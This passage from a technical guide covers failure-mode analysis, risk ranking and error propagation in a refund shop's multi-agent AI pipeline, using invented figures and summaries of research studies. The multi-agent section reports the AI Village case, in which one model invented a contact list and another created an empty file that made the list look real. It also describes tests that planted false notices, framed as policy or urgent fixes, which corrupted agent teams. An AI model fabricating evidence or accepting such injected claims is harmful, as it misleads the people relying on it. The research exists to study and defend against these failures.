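The fault tests showed that an outdated parcel status costs the refund shop far more than an error message does. To decide what to fix first, the shop also needs to know how often each fault occurs and how long it lasts before anyone notices. Reliability engineers combine all three factors in a failure mode, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a table with one row for each way in which each component can fail.

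### One row for each failure mode

The classic instructions are the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The department cancelled the standard in 1998, but military and space engineers still use it. Its scope excludes software, so the shop has to adapt it.

An analysis under the standard records each failure's local effect, on the component itself, and its end effect, on the whole system. In the shop's analysis, the local effect is what the agent receives or does, and the end effect is what happens to customers or to the shop's money. The figures are invented.

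| Dependency | Failure mode | Local effect | Final effect | Severity | Frequency | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Two-hour outage | No agent can take a step | Refunds go out late | Negligible | 10 a year | Within minutes |
| Tracking server | Error message | Decision agent has no status | Staff check parcels by hand | Negligible | 12 a year | Within minutes |
| Tracking server | Out-of-date status | Decision agent reads "in transit" | Refunds for parcels that arrived | Critical | 2 days a year | Perhaps at the end of the month |
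| Payment service | Lost confirmations | Payment agent sends refunds again | Customers receive double payments | Critical | Once a year | At the nightly ledger check |
| Identity service | Missing permission | Refund tool disappears from the list | No refunds go out | Negligible; critical after 24 hours | 2 a year | When the queue grows |
| Order database | Another customer's record | Decision agent quotes the wrong address | A stranger learns where a customer lives | Critical | Unknown | If the recipient complains |

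The tracking server has two rows because its two failures have almost nothing in common and differ in severity by two levels.

The shop earlier rated a day of false parcel statuses as marginal, at $2,000. The same failure is critical here because the Department of Defense bases severity on the worst consequence a failure could have. In the weeks before Christmas, the shop receives twice as many claims for missing parcels, so a day of false statuses could cost $4,000.

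Severity depends only on a failure's final effect. If an old status leads to a wrong approval, then a wrong payment and a $40 loss, rating each step would count that loss three times. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues, 2026) follows the same rule in scoring the routes by which a failure can spread through an agent.

The analyst normally assumes that nothing else is broken. But if nobody can detect a failure, the standard requires the analyst to consider what a second failure would add, since the first will still be there when the second occurs. The shop might not discover the out-of-date statuses until it compares its refunds with the carrier's records at the end of the month, so the analyst should ask what happens if that comparison fails too.

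To help analysts find failure modes, the standard lists typical conditions, such as operating too early, failing to stop on time and losing output. These suit agents fairly well. For example, a payment agent operates too early if it pays a claim before the decision agent has approved it. But the closest the list comes to a plausible false answer is "degraded output", so a team working with agents should add false answers as a separate condition.

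Language models can draft the rows. According to the review *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), they speed up the writing and suggest new failure modes, but their estimates of severity, occurrence and detection are inconsistent, so people have to check them.

For the frequency column, the standard offers a formula called the criticality number:

*C* = *β* × *α* × *λ* × *t*

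Here *λ* is how often the component fails in any way, *t* is the operating time, *α* is the share of those failures that are of this type, and *β* is the probability that a failure of this type leads to the loss. Suppose the tracking server fails 20 times a year, a tenth of those failures leave statuses out of date for a day, and every such day leads to wrong refunds. Then *C* is 1 × 0.1 × 20 = 2 a year. Under the standard, the analyst estimates *β* by judgement, using 1 for a certain loss and 0.1 or less for one that is only possible. The shop can instead measure *β* by fault injection.

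This formula doesn't include severity, so the analyst calculates *C* separately for each severity level and plots frequency against severity. A frequent nuisance and a rare disaster therefore appear in different parts of the chart.

### The risk priority number and its critics

Many manufacturers also reduce each row to one figure, the risk priority number. They grade severity, likelihood of occurrence and difficulty of detection each from 1 to 10, and multiply the three grades.

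Suppose the shop rates a leak of its entire customer database 10 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 3 for detection, and rates late refunds 3, 5 and 4. Both failures score 60, although only the leak could put the shop out of business.

Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, traces this defect to multiplying the grades. The grades put failures in order but don't measure the distances between them, so a severity of 6 needn't be twice as bad as a severity of 3, and the product of such grades has no clear meaning. The method also reduces 1,000 possible combinations of grades to 120 scores. Fifteen combinations score 360, for example. One describes a safety hazard that affects about a third of cars and that engineers have a fair chance of catching at the design stage. Another describes an equally common cosmetic flaw that they can't catch.

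Defenders of the method have tried several repairs. Carnegie Mellon University's *Risk Priority Number* (2014) lets analysts give each scale a weight. When the grades are multiplied together, the weights don't change the ranking, because doubling every severity grade doubles every score. The slides also offer a weighted sum, which lets severity count for more but still treats the grades as measurements.

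Car makers used to add a rule that any failure with a severity of 9 or 10 needed attention, whatever its score. In 2019, the American and German car industries' joint manual replaced the score with a table of action priorities. The table gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection (Quality Digest). SAE International (2021), a vehicle engineering standards body, has since added the method to its own standard.

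Wheeler suggests writing the grades side by side instead of multiplying them. On five-point scales, the database leak might be graded 5, 1 and 2, which gives 512, and the late refunds 2, 3 and 2, which gives 232. Sorting these codes in descending order ranks failures by severity, then by occurrence, then by detection.

Readers of Wheeler's column objected that severity can count for too much. One asked whether 811 is really a higher risk than 799. Another, Christopher Vallee, described safety teams that keep spending on work at 1,000 feet because a fall would be worse, while people at 10 feet have 60 accidents a month. The objection is sound, because on the shop's scale a $40,000 loss once in 50 years would outrank a $39,000 loss every month. Ranking by severity first is a good way to choose which failures to examine first, particularly before launch, when nobody knows the frequencies, but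 it is a poor way to divide a budget.

Researchers keep proposing multiplied scores. Karim and colleagues, for example, multiply five factors, including frequency and severity, and divide the product by the effectiveness of the controls. They define effectiveness as the probability of a catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them, so the divisor does measure something. But most of the other inputs in their examples are default values, and the scores have no particular unit. A warehouse robot, for instance, scores 2,563,283. They advise using the scores only for comparison.

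### Expected yearly loss

One of Wheeler's readers proposed replacing the severity grade with a cost in dollars and the other grades with probabilities. Multiplication then makes sense, and the result is an expected loss. Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, give the usual formula for the total risk per year:

*R* = Σ *f* × *c*

For each possible failure, *f* is how many times a year it occurs and *c* is what it costs each time. The table gives both for three failures in the refund pipeline. It assumes that both days of out-of-date statuses fall in the Christmas rush and that the agent pays all 100 undeserved claims each day. The cost of an outage is mostly overtime for staff who answer complaints and clear the queue.

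| Failure | Times a year | Cost each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hour outage at the model provider | 10 | 2 hours × $200 = $400 | $4,000 |
| Day of out-of-date tracking data | 2 | 100 wrong refunds × $40 = $4,000 | $8,000 |
| Lost payment confirmations | 1 | 500 double payments × $40 = $20,000 | $20,000 |

Ranking these failures by number of incidents would have reversed their order. Staff probably also remember the outages best, because they happen nearly every month and everyone notices them.

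The table has no column for detection because the time to detection is already part of the cost.

All the figures are guesses to some extent, so the shop should check whether the order survives reasonable changes to them.

| Change | Model outages | Old tracking data | Lost confirmations | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $4,000 | $8,000 | $20,000 | Lost confirmations |
| Customers return half the double payments | $4,000 | $8,000 | $10,000 | Lost confirmations |
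| The agent makes only 32 extra wrong refunds per 100 claims, as in the fault test | $4,000 | $2,560 | $20,000 | Lost confirmations |
| Tracking data is out of date on six days, not two | $4,000 | $24,000 | $20,000 | Old tracking data |
| Confirmations are lost once in ten years | $4,000 | $8,000 | $2,000 | Old tracking data |

The order is fragile, especially at the bottom. Lost confirmations stay at the top unless they happen less often than once every two and a half years or the tracking data is out of date on more than five days a year. The results of the fault test, in which the server supplied the time of each status, would move the tracking data from second place to last.

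Even if the shop's incident log is perfect, the frequencies are uncertain because there are few incidents in a year. If failures occur independently at a steady rate, a log showing one incident of lost confirmations is consistent with a true rate anywhere from one in 40 years to more than five a year, at 95% confidence. The expected loss could be as low as $500 or as high as $111,000. The range is about $1,000 to $29,000 for the tracking data and $1,900 to $7,400 for the outages. These ranges overlap, so one year of data isn't enough to rank the three failures by expected loss.

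The shop can still act on such figures. The ranking depends most on how often confirmations are lost, so better information about that is worth paying for. The payment company may be able to supply several years of incident reports.

The largest loss also isn't necessarily the first to fix. In the fault test, showing the time of each status prevented 37 wrong refunds per 100 claims, which would save $2,960 a year if there were two bad days. If an engineer can make that change in an afternoon, it should probably come before a three-month payment project.

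The misdirected address has no price, so it stays out of this table and keeps its critical rating.

### Importance measures

Expected loss treats each failure separately. When a system has backups, a component's importance depends on which other components are working, and reliability engineers have measures that account for this.

Take a different agent, which answers customers' questions about parcels. It needs a model, which is unavailable 1% of the time, and an identity service, unavailable 0.1% of the time. It also needs either a tracker, unavailable 5% of the time, or a backup tracker, unavailable 10% of the time. If all these failures are independent, both trackers are down together 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of the time, and the agent's availability is:

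0.99 × 0.999 × (1 − 0.005) ≈ 0.984

The agent is therefore unavailable about 1.6% of the time, or 140 hours a year.

Rausand's *Component Importance* describes several ways to compare the components of such a system. Birnbaum importance is the system's availability when a component is certainly working, minus its availability when the component has certainly failed. For the tracker, these are 0.989 and 0.890, so its importance is about 0.10. This is also the probability that the model and identity service are up and the backup is down, in which case the system works if the tracker works and fails if it fails.

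Risk achievement worth is the system's unavailability when a component has failed, divided by the system's normal unavailability. If the tracker is down, the agent is unavailable 11% of the time instead of the usual 1.6%, so the tracker's risk achievement worth is 6.9.

A component's improvement potential is how much the system's availability would increase if that component never failed. It equals the component's Birnbaum importance multiplied by its unavailability. The last column of the table gives it in hours.

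| Component | Unavailable | Birnbaum importance | Risk achievement worth | Downtime avoided if it never failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1% | 0.99 | 63 | 87 hours a year |
| Identity service | 0.1% | 0.99 | 63 | 9 hours a year |
| Tracker | 5% | 0.10 | 6.9 | 43 hours a year |
| Backup tracker | 10% | 0.05 | 3.8 | 43 hours a year |

The identity service matches the model on the two measures of what happens when a component fails, but comes last on the measure of how much could be gained by improving it. The company should guard the identity service carefully because the agent stops whenever the service does, but paying to make it more reliable would achieve little because it hardly ever fails.

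The tracker's Birnbaum importance is twice the backup's, although the tracker fails half as often. A component's Birnbaum importance depends only on the rest of the system, not on its own reliability. Losing the tracker does more harm than losing the backup because it leaves the agent with the less reliable source.

PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis*, a software manual, recommends Birnbaum importance when the same effort would reduce every component's unavailability by the same amount. This is rarely the case. An engineer might reduce the backup's unavailability from 10% to 9%, but the identity service's unavailability is only 0.1%, so it can't fall by a full percentage point.

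The manual recommends setting maintenance priorities by criticality importance, which is the probability that a component is responsible when the system is down. It equals the component's improvement potential divided by the system's total unavailability. If the parcel agent stops for an unknown reason, there is a 62% chance that the model is responsible, a 31% chance that both trackers are down and a 6% chance that the identity service is responsible, so the engineer on duty should check them in that order.

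Much of this work comes from nuclear power. In *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983) defined such measures to evaluate the safety functions of nuclear plants. *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reports that risk achievement worth and the Fussell-Vesely measure are the usual choices for sorting a plant's components into categories. Rausand notes that the Fussell-Vesely measure gives similar results to criticality importance.

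The measures have two serious weaknesses when applied to agents. They usually assume that components fail independently, which is wrong if both trackers run in the same data centre. They also treat each component as either working or not, but a backup helps only if something prompts the agent to use it.

Suppose the tracker is running but returns an old status. The agent has no reason to consult the backup, so it gives the customer the false answer. If the analyst adds this failure mode as a separate event, its Birnbaum importance is about 0.94, compared with 0.10 for an outage of the same tracker, because the backup protects well against outages but not at all against false answers. A company that calculated only the importance of outages would conclude that the tracker hardly matters.

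### Ranking with little data

A new agent has no incident log, and it may fail in ways nobody has seen before. Gutfraind and Bier argue that a full probabilistic analysis is impractical for most systems built on language models, because analysts can't list all possible outcomes or estimate their probabilities. They suggest starting with FMECA and other qualitative methods, then moving towards probabilities as data accumulates.

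The Department of Defense provides five frequency levels for this situation, from "frequent" to "extremely unlikely". They are awkward to apply to an agent because the standard defines them as shares of a component's total probability of failure. A failure mode is "frequent" if it accounts for more than 20% of that total, even if the component fails once a decade. It is simpler to ask whether a failure happens about 100 times a year, ten times a year, once a year, or once in ten years.

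These frequency levels rise in tenfold steps, as the shop's severity levels do, which allows one exception to the earlier advice against doing arithmetic with levels. If the team numbers both scales from the bottom, it can add the two numbers for each row, because adding steps on a tenfold scale multiplies the underlying quantities. Each extra point in the total means roughly ten times the expected loss. The totals are crude, since each level covers a tenfold range and the expected losses of two rows with the same total may differ by a factor of nearly 100. But they take only an afternoon to work out and are enough to separate the top of the list from the bottom.

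A failure that has never happened shouldn't get a frequency of zero. If the payment service has gone a year without losing a confirmation, the true rate could still be as high as three a year, at 95% confidence, which would cost $60,000 a year at $20,000 each. To improve the estimate, the shop could ask its suppliers how often their other customers have had this failure, or ask several engineers for estimates. Touzet and colleagues recommend questioning experts in a structured way, checking how accurate each one tends to be, and stating the uncertainty explicitly. For example, the shop might have three engineers each write down a low, a likely and a high figure before they discuss them.

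Broad categories are faster still. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) sorts uses of agents into four tiers, from those that can cause irreversible harm to those whose output people can easily check. A company could use these tiers to decide which of its agents to analyse first, but they are less helpful for ranking failures within one agent. When Syed and colleagues rated 12 example failures by scope, reversibility, autonomy and detectability, they put five in the top category and seven in the next. They describe these ratings as illustrative and assumed high-stakes uses throughout, but the ratings give little help in setting priorities because none fall in the lower half of the scale.

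Rausand's advice on gathering data works with all these methods. An analyst can start with rough estimates, calculate which components matter most, and spend most of the time finding good figures for those. With agents, a component may look unimportant only because its worst failure was never listed, so the team should check that the list of failure modes is complete before it stops collecting data.

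### Rare and very large losses

Suppose a leak of the shop's whole customer database would cost $2 million and can be expected once in 200 years. The expected loss is $10,000 a year, the same as for a nuisance that costs $10,000 every year. The shop could budget for the nuisance, but the leak could bankrupt it.

Conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst years (commonly the worst 5%), distinguishes the nuisance from the leak. The nuisance costs $10,000 every year, so its conditional value at risk is also $10,000. The leak costs $2 million in one year out of 200 and nothing in the others, so its average loss over the worst ten of those years is $200,000.

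This figure still depends on a probability that the shop can't estimate. If the true rate is once in 100 years, the figure doubles, and the shop won't operate long enough to tell the two rates apart from its incident log. For losses it couldn't survive, the shop shouldn't rely on the probability at all. Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates for most risks with firm guarantees against unacceptable outcomes. For the shop, a firm guarantee might be a database permission that lets an agent read only one customer's record at a time. This limit would hold however badly the agent behaved, unless it obtained another credential.

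So the shop should use two lists. Catastrophic failures go on a short list, and each needs a hard limit or a named manager who has accepted the risk. Everything else goes on the second list, ranked by expected loss.

### A test of sorting by severity

Severity can also determine which alerts people investigate once an agent is running. In the June test of an auditing system by Boston and colleagues, fixed rules sent only 243 of 10,453 findings (2.3%) to people.

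Of those 243 findings, 220 were false alarms from one monitor, which reported missing documents once in every run. The simulator had counted hidden files created by macOS, so its expected total was 20 documents when there were only 10. Without this monitor, the rules would have sent 23 findings out of 10,233 to people, or about 0.2%.

One monitor produced 10,057 findings rated marginal, all because the system read every document as an invoice. The rules sent none of them to a person because each was minor on its own. Yet this defect helped hide the errors that the researchers had planted in 100 sets of documents, and they rightly argue that a team should repair such defects before trying to detect subtler errors. Rating each alert separately can miss a problem that produces thousands of minor alerts, so the shop should group alerts by cause and rate each group.

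The rules used severity alone, because the researchers had no realistic way to estimate probability or exposure from one test system. The synthetic documents covered a single audit procedure. The system had two known defects, and it reported no errors in any document, even where errors had been planted. The study therefore measures how much review work the rules save, but not how many serious failures they miss.

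### Signs of bad work

A single score for each tool can combine failures with very different consequences. A score of "medium" for the tracking server would average a harmless error message with a false status that costs thousands of dollars, and would describe neither accurately. AgentRiskBOM's score is coarser still because it covers a whole agent. A reviewer should ask which failure mode a score refers to.

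A worksheet may also have several rows for each tool but none for a silent failure. The reviewer can look for rows in which the dependency fails but returns a normal-looking result. If every entry in the detection column is "alert" or "error log", the team has probably listed only the failures that its monitoring already catches.

Some rankings give expected losses as exact figures with no ranges. A figure such as $8,212 a year suggests that someone multiplied guesses without rounding the result. A reviewer can test the ranking by doubling or halving the least certain input and checking whether the order changes. If the author can't say which input is least certain, nobody has run this test before.

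A team that has to act on every score above a threshold will be tempted to adjust its grades until most rows fall just below it. A cluster of scores just below the threshold is a reason to ask for the evidence behind each grade.

A careful ranking can also have no effect. The Department of Defense wrote in 1980 that probably the greatest criticism of FMECA was that it had done little to improve designs, chiefly because analysts worked too late and apart from the designers. The reviewer should ask what the shop has changed because of the ranking, and who decided to leave the highest-ranked dependencies as they are.

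## Tracing whether a failure spreads through a chain of agents

The ranking rates each failure by its final effect, such as a payment to the wrong customer. The refund shop can work out those effects by hand because it has only three agents. In a system with dozens of agents, or with a few that share notes, an error can cause damage far from where it began. An analyst then must find out where the error can spread, how much of it will get there, and where a check would stop it.

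A cascade is a failure in one component that causes failures in others that depend on it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for cases in which one agent produces a wrong output and the next accepts it as valid input.

### Everything a failure can reach

The blast radius of a failure is the set of components, users and outcomes that it can reach. To find everything the failure could reach, the analyst starts at the failed component and lists everything that uses its output, then everything that uses those outputs, and so on until the list stops growing. This requires a graph, built from code and run-time records, whose arrows point in the direction information flows, which is the reverse of the direction of dependency. The decision agent depends on the tracking server, so a false status travels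 from the server to the agent.

For the tracking server, the list contains the decision agent, the payment agent, the payment service, the ledger and the customer. A fault in the order database can also reach the warehouse, which a diagram of the refund pipeline would leave out.

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, turn reachability into a rule for financial firms. Their program tests every agent in a firm's inventory and blocks any agent that has a failed or blocked agent anywhere upstream. In a simulation with 17 agents and 15 links, they made the agent that coordinates trades fail its test. The program blocked six others, two that use its output directly and four further downstream, while the remaining ten kept running. The rule ignores healthy inputs, so it blocked an agent that raises alerts when trades break a limit even though that agent also had a healthy source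 of data.

The six are exactly the failed agent's descendants, and Narayanan and Nagaraj prove that this always holds. Any blocked agent can be traced back to the upstream agent that caused the block. If that agent didn't fail its own test, something further upstream must have blocked it, so the trace continues. Because the graph is finite and has no loops, the trace must eventually end at a failed agent.

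This result follows from the rule, so it holds whether or not errors spread this way. The simulation used no language model and provides no evidence that the six agents would have produced anything wrong. Reachability gives an upper limit on the damage if the graph is complete.

Acting on an upper limit can stop work that the fault doesn't affect. Under this rule, a fault in the shop's tracking server would block the payment agent, although about 800 of the day's 1,000 requests never involve the server. The shop would do better to trace how far the fault spreads in each request and hold back only the refunds that relied on a parcel's status.

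Narayanan and Nagaraj also score how deep each blocked agent is in the cascade, adding 15 points for every failed agent upstream and 5 for every blocked one. An agent that formats reports scored highest, with 25. Because the score counts contaminated upstream agents, a report formatter can outrank an agent that moves money.

### Weighting reach by probability and importance

A better estimate takes account of how likely the failure is to affect each component and how much that component matters. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, do this in GuardedAct, a program that vets repairs proposed by a language model for a failing cloud service. It calculates the blast radius of a repair as:

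*B* = Σ *w*(*s*) × *p*(*s*)

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the one under repair. The weight *w*(*s*) is the service's traffic, scaled from 0 to 1, and *p*(*s*) is the probability that the repair will degrade the service. GuardedAct estimates *p*(*s*) by trying the repair on a simulated copy of the system and measuring the fraction of a simulated minute during which the service is much slower or returns many more errors.

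In 500 trials on a demonstration social network, GuardedAct's repairs harmed 5.2% of previously healthy services, compared with 25.6% when the model's repairs ran unchecked. The formula accounts for only part of this difference, because GuardedAct also factors in how easily each repair can be reversed and passed 35% of actions to people.

The formula needs two changes to suit agents. The shop should measure importance by the loss in dollars, because traffic is a poor measure for the reasons given earlier. It should also weight only final outcomes, as in the ranking, to avoid counting one loss several times. The table applies the changed formula to an invented fault that makes the order database mark some cancelled orders as paid.

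| Outcome | Probability that the fault causes it | Loss per day if it does | Expected loss per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds for orders that nobody paid for | 0.2 | $8,000 | $1,600 |
| Goods shipped for cancelled orders | 0.9 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Mistaken thank-you emails | 1 | $10 | $10 |

The fault can reach all three outcomes, so reachability alone doesn't distinguish them. The weighted total is $2,510 a day, and the least likely outcome accounts for nearly two-thirds of it.

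Cai and colleagues chose the three-step limit because effects further away made up less than 2% of the degradation in a pilot study. Slowness may well fade with distance as other services absorb the extra load, but a false parcel status can pass through any number of steps unchanged. The customer who receives a wrong refund is four steps from the tracking server, so the limit would leave the customer out.

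### Loops and shared memory

If the shop lets the payment agent send unclear approvals back to the decision agent, each agent is downstream of the other, so an error that reaches one can reach both. A search for descendants still finds every agent the error could reach, but it can't show what happens to an error that passes through the loop several times.

Narayanan and Nagaraj handle loops by making a separate copy of each agent for every round, so that the first-round payment agent feeds the second-round decision agent. The unrolled graph has no loops. With three agents and a limit of four rounds, it has up to 12 nodes. The software that runs the agents must enforce the limit, because the graph doesn't cover a fifth round.

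Shared memory, such as the stored session in AgentFlow's example, also links agents that never send each other messages. The analyst should add each shared file, set of notes or conversation history to the graph as a separate component, with an arrow from every agent that writes to it and an arrow to every agent that reads it.

Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked for the list, Claude Sonnet created an empty file named as if it were an export of the list, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, even though people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. The models are old now, but a file like this would still be easy to overlook in a graph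 that contained only messages.

Memory can also carry an error from one request to the next. After a day of false statuses, the shop's decision agent might save a note that the carrier loses many parcels in one district. The note could influence claims for weeks after somebody repairs the tracking server. To represent this, the unrolled graph needs a copy of the memory for each day as well as for each round.

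### One false statement in six agent frameworks

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, measured how far a single error spreads. They used six popular frameworks to build teams of three or four agents. Two teams were chains, two were stars (a manager directs the workers), and two were meshes (every agent reads the same conversation). They gave one agent in each team a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. They counted an agent as adopting the error if it repeated the notice or relied on it, but not if it mentioned the notice to reject it.

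In five of the six teams, every agent adopted the error. In the sixth, a chain built with LangChain, 89.2% of agents did on average. The error moved through the chains one agent at a time and spread through the meshes within three messages. Some teams included a reviewer, but this didn't reliably stop the error.

These figures are probably near the top of the range, because the researchers put the notice in the first agent's system instructions, which a model normally treats as authoritative. The test shows how far an error can spread once an agent accepts it, but not how easily an agent accepts one.

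In the star networks, an error that began with the manager reached every agent, but the infection rate for an error that began with a worker was only 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. Reachability alone would have given the same result for both starting points, because a worker's error can reach the whole team through the manager.

Xie and colleagues also adapted a model of epidemics to predict whether an error will grow. It uses the probability *β* that an agent with the error passes it to a particular neighbour in one round, and the probability *δ* that an agent drops the error. In the early rounds, the error spreads if:

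*β* × *ρ* > *δ*

Here *ρ* is the spectral radius of the graph, the size of the largest eigenvalue of its table of links. It measures how strongly the links feed back on themselves. In a mesh of four agents, each agent hears from the other three, so *ρ* is 3. For one such mesh, the researchers estimated *β* at 0.26 and *δ* at 0.10. Since 0.26 × 3 = 0.78 is much larger than 0.10, the error should grow, initially by about 68% a round.

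The condition doesn't work for a simple pipeline. In a one-way chain nothing returns to its starting point, so *ρ* is 0 and the condition predicts no growth, even if every agent passes on every error. But in the two chains the error reached 89.2% and 100% of the agents. The refund shop also has a one-way chain, so the condition would wrongly predict no growth there too. Xie and colleagues describe their indicator as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. It is most useful for teams of agents that work in rounds or share a conversation.

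The full epidemic model fits the chains well when it follows the error agent by agent. But *β* and *δ* were fitted to the same curves used to test the model, so the close fit isn't evidence that the model can forecast spread in a new system.

### How readily agents accept errors

An agent that receives an error may correct it, weaken it, pass it on unchanged or make it worse, whereas reachability analysis treats every error as passing to the next agent. In the earlier fault test, the shop's decision agent stopped an outdated parcel status about two times in three when it could see the update time. The payment agent pays whatever the decision agent approves. If payment confirmations go missing, it may pay twice and double the loss.

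Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) are more pessimistic in an earlier report from the same Australian institute, *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. They write that an agent "typically accepts the flawed input uncritically". In their hypothetical example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and other agents then order the materials, rearrange the factory and book a fleet of trucks. The example is plausible, but the report gives no data on how often this happens.

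Their 2026 report adds some evidence from a study by Barrak of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors.

In other measurements, however, most errors that entered at a single agent did not change whether the final answer was correct. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent workflow that answer questions from Wikipedia. When every agent that read the shared material saw the error, accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on average, depending on the model. When only one agent saw it, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points.

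This doesn't prove that the agents were sceptical, because the other agents still had the correct material and could answer from it. In the refund shop, by contrast, only the decision agent sees the parcel's status, so the payment agent has nothing to check the decision agent's output against. Some workflows also had little accuracy to lose. Before anybody planted an error, one model answered only 34% of questions correctly in one workflow and 38% in another.

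An error's wording seems to matter a great deal. In a second set of tests, Xie and colleagues sent the false claim as an ordinary message. When stated plainly, the claim seldom affected the final result, except in one combination of framework and task, where it did so 46.7% of the time. When presented as company policy or an urgent security fix, it corrupted the final result in 77–100% of runs in five frameworks and 32–52% in the sixth.

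Agents accept many errors uncritically, especially when the source looks official and they can't easily check it, but this is not a general rule. In the airline tests described earlier, one model always reread the booking and another never did. Agents probably give a tool's reply some of the authority they give a company policy, so the shop should measure how often errors pass through each link rather than assume that its decision agent will question the tracking server's replies.

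### Predicting spread from each agent's response

Testing every error at every point in a large system would take too many runs. Yu and colleagues' method, REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents), measures how each agent responds to errors and combines these measurements to predict what happens at the end of the chain.

REPA runs each question twice under the same settings, once unchanged and once with a planted error. A separate language model then scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input differs between the two runs and how much its output differs. It gives separate scores for four kinds of error, including factual errors and invented content.

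REPA uses these pairs to estimate how changes in the outputs of upstream agents combine to change each agent's input, and how a change in that input changes the agent's output. Multiplying the two estimates gives the strength of each link. A strength of 0.5 means half of an error gets through, 0 means the agent removes the error completely, and anything above 1 means the agent makes the error larger.

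REPA puts the link strengths into a matrix *W*. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives *W*², which holds the combined strength of every route with two links, and *W*³ does the same for routes with three. The total effect of each agent on every other is the sum:

*S* = *I* + *W* + *W*² + … + *W*ᴸ

*I* is the identity matrix, which represents an error that stays where it is, and *L* is the number of links in the longest route. The sum can stop at the *L*th power of *W* because higher powers are zero. When agents work in rounds, REPA first unrolls the loop by making a separate copy of each agent for every round, so the sum is always finite.

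Once it has the link strengths, REPA can make a prediction from only the graph and the size of the initial error. The researchers compared REPA with direct regression, which relates the initial error to the final one and ignores the agents in between. Each method ranked conditions by how strongly the final output would respond. REPA's rank correlation with the measured order averaged 0.84 across three models, against 0.47 for direct regression (1 would be a perfect match).

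REPA did much less well at predicting the size of the final error. It was off by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 for direct regression, and its rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93 across ten subject areas. An engineer could use REPA to decide which links to examine first, but shouldn't use its output to estimate financial losses.

The evidence is also narrow, because all three models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family and all the tasks were question answering. It doesn't show how well the method works for agents that issue refunds. The model that scored the differences also received a description of the planted error. It was told not to treat the description as evidence, but the description may still have influenced its scores.

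Another weakness is that REPA's link strengths can't be negative, so errors that arrive by two routes always add up. REPA can't represent a careful agent noticing that two reports contradict each other and rejecting both, which is what the shop would want its payment agent to do.

REPA can also help trace a failure back to its source. When several agents do worse than usual, it subtracts from each agent's decline the part that its upstream agents explain. The agent with the largest remainder is the likely source. When the researchers disabled the first agent in a workflow, this method identified it 77% of the time, compared with 43% for choosing the agent whose own output had changed most.

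About 100 measurements per agent gave reasonably stable estimates, and another 50 improved them only slightly. The shop could get about 100 measurements per agent from the past claims it already uses for fault tests.

### An example with three agents

Suppose the intake agent misreads the order number in a customer's email and sends the wrong number to both the decision agent and the payment agent. The error has a size of 1 when it enters the intake agent, whose response to it is 0.8. All the figures are invented, and the links have these strengths:

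| From | To | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Intake agent | Decision agent | 0.5 |
| Decision agent | Payment agent | 0.6 |
| Intake agent | Payment agent | 0.3 |

The error can reach the payment agent by two routes. The route through the decision agent has a strength of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is the entry in *W*². The direct route also has a strength of 0.3, which is the entry in *W*. These strengths add up to 0.6, so the final error is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.

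The shop can afford one check that would halve the error at a single point.

| Place of the check | Calculation | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3) | 0.48 |
| Link from the decision agent to the payment agent | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3) | 0.36 |
| Direct link from the intake agent to the payment agent | 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.15) | 0.36 |
| The intake agent's output | 0.4 × (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.3) | 0.24 |
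| The payment agent's output, before any money moves | 0.48 ÷ 2 | 0.24 |

A check on either link still lets the error spread by the other route. The last two checks work better because the error must go through them whichever route it takes.

A check on the intake agent's output and a check just before payment are equally good against a misread order number. A false parcel status enters later, at the decision agent, so only the check before payment has a chance of catching it. The intake check is better if agents act before the payment step, since the decision agent might, for instance, email the wrong customer before the request reaches the payment agent. The shop should probably start with the check before payment, because payment mistakes are the hardest to undo.

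The link strengths in this example are sizes, not probabilities. If they were the probabilities that a fault passes from one agent to the next, the chance that it arrives by at least one of two independent routes would be 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51, and the final figure would be 0.8 × 0.51 ≈ 0.41. Before combining the numbers, an analyst has to decide whether the tests measured sizes or probabilities.

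Loops can change where the shop should intervene. Suppose the payment agent returns unclear cases to the decision agent. If the strengths around that loop multiply to 0.3, each round adds only 30% as much error as the one before. If they multiply to 1.2, each round adds 20% more error than the one before, and a strict limit on the number of rounds may help more than any single check.

### Checks on the messages between agents

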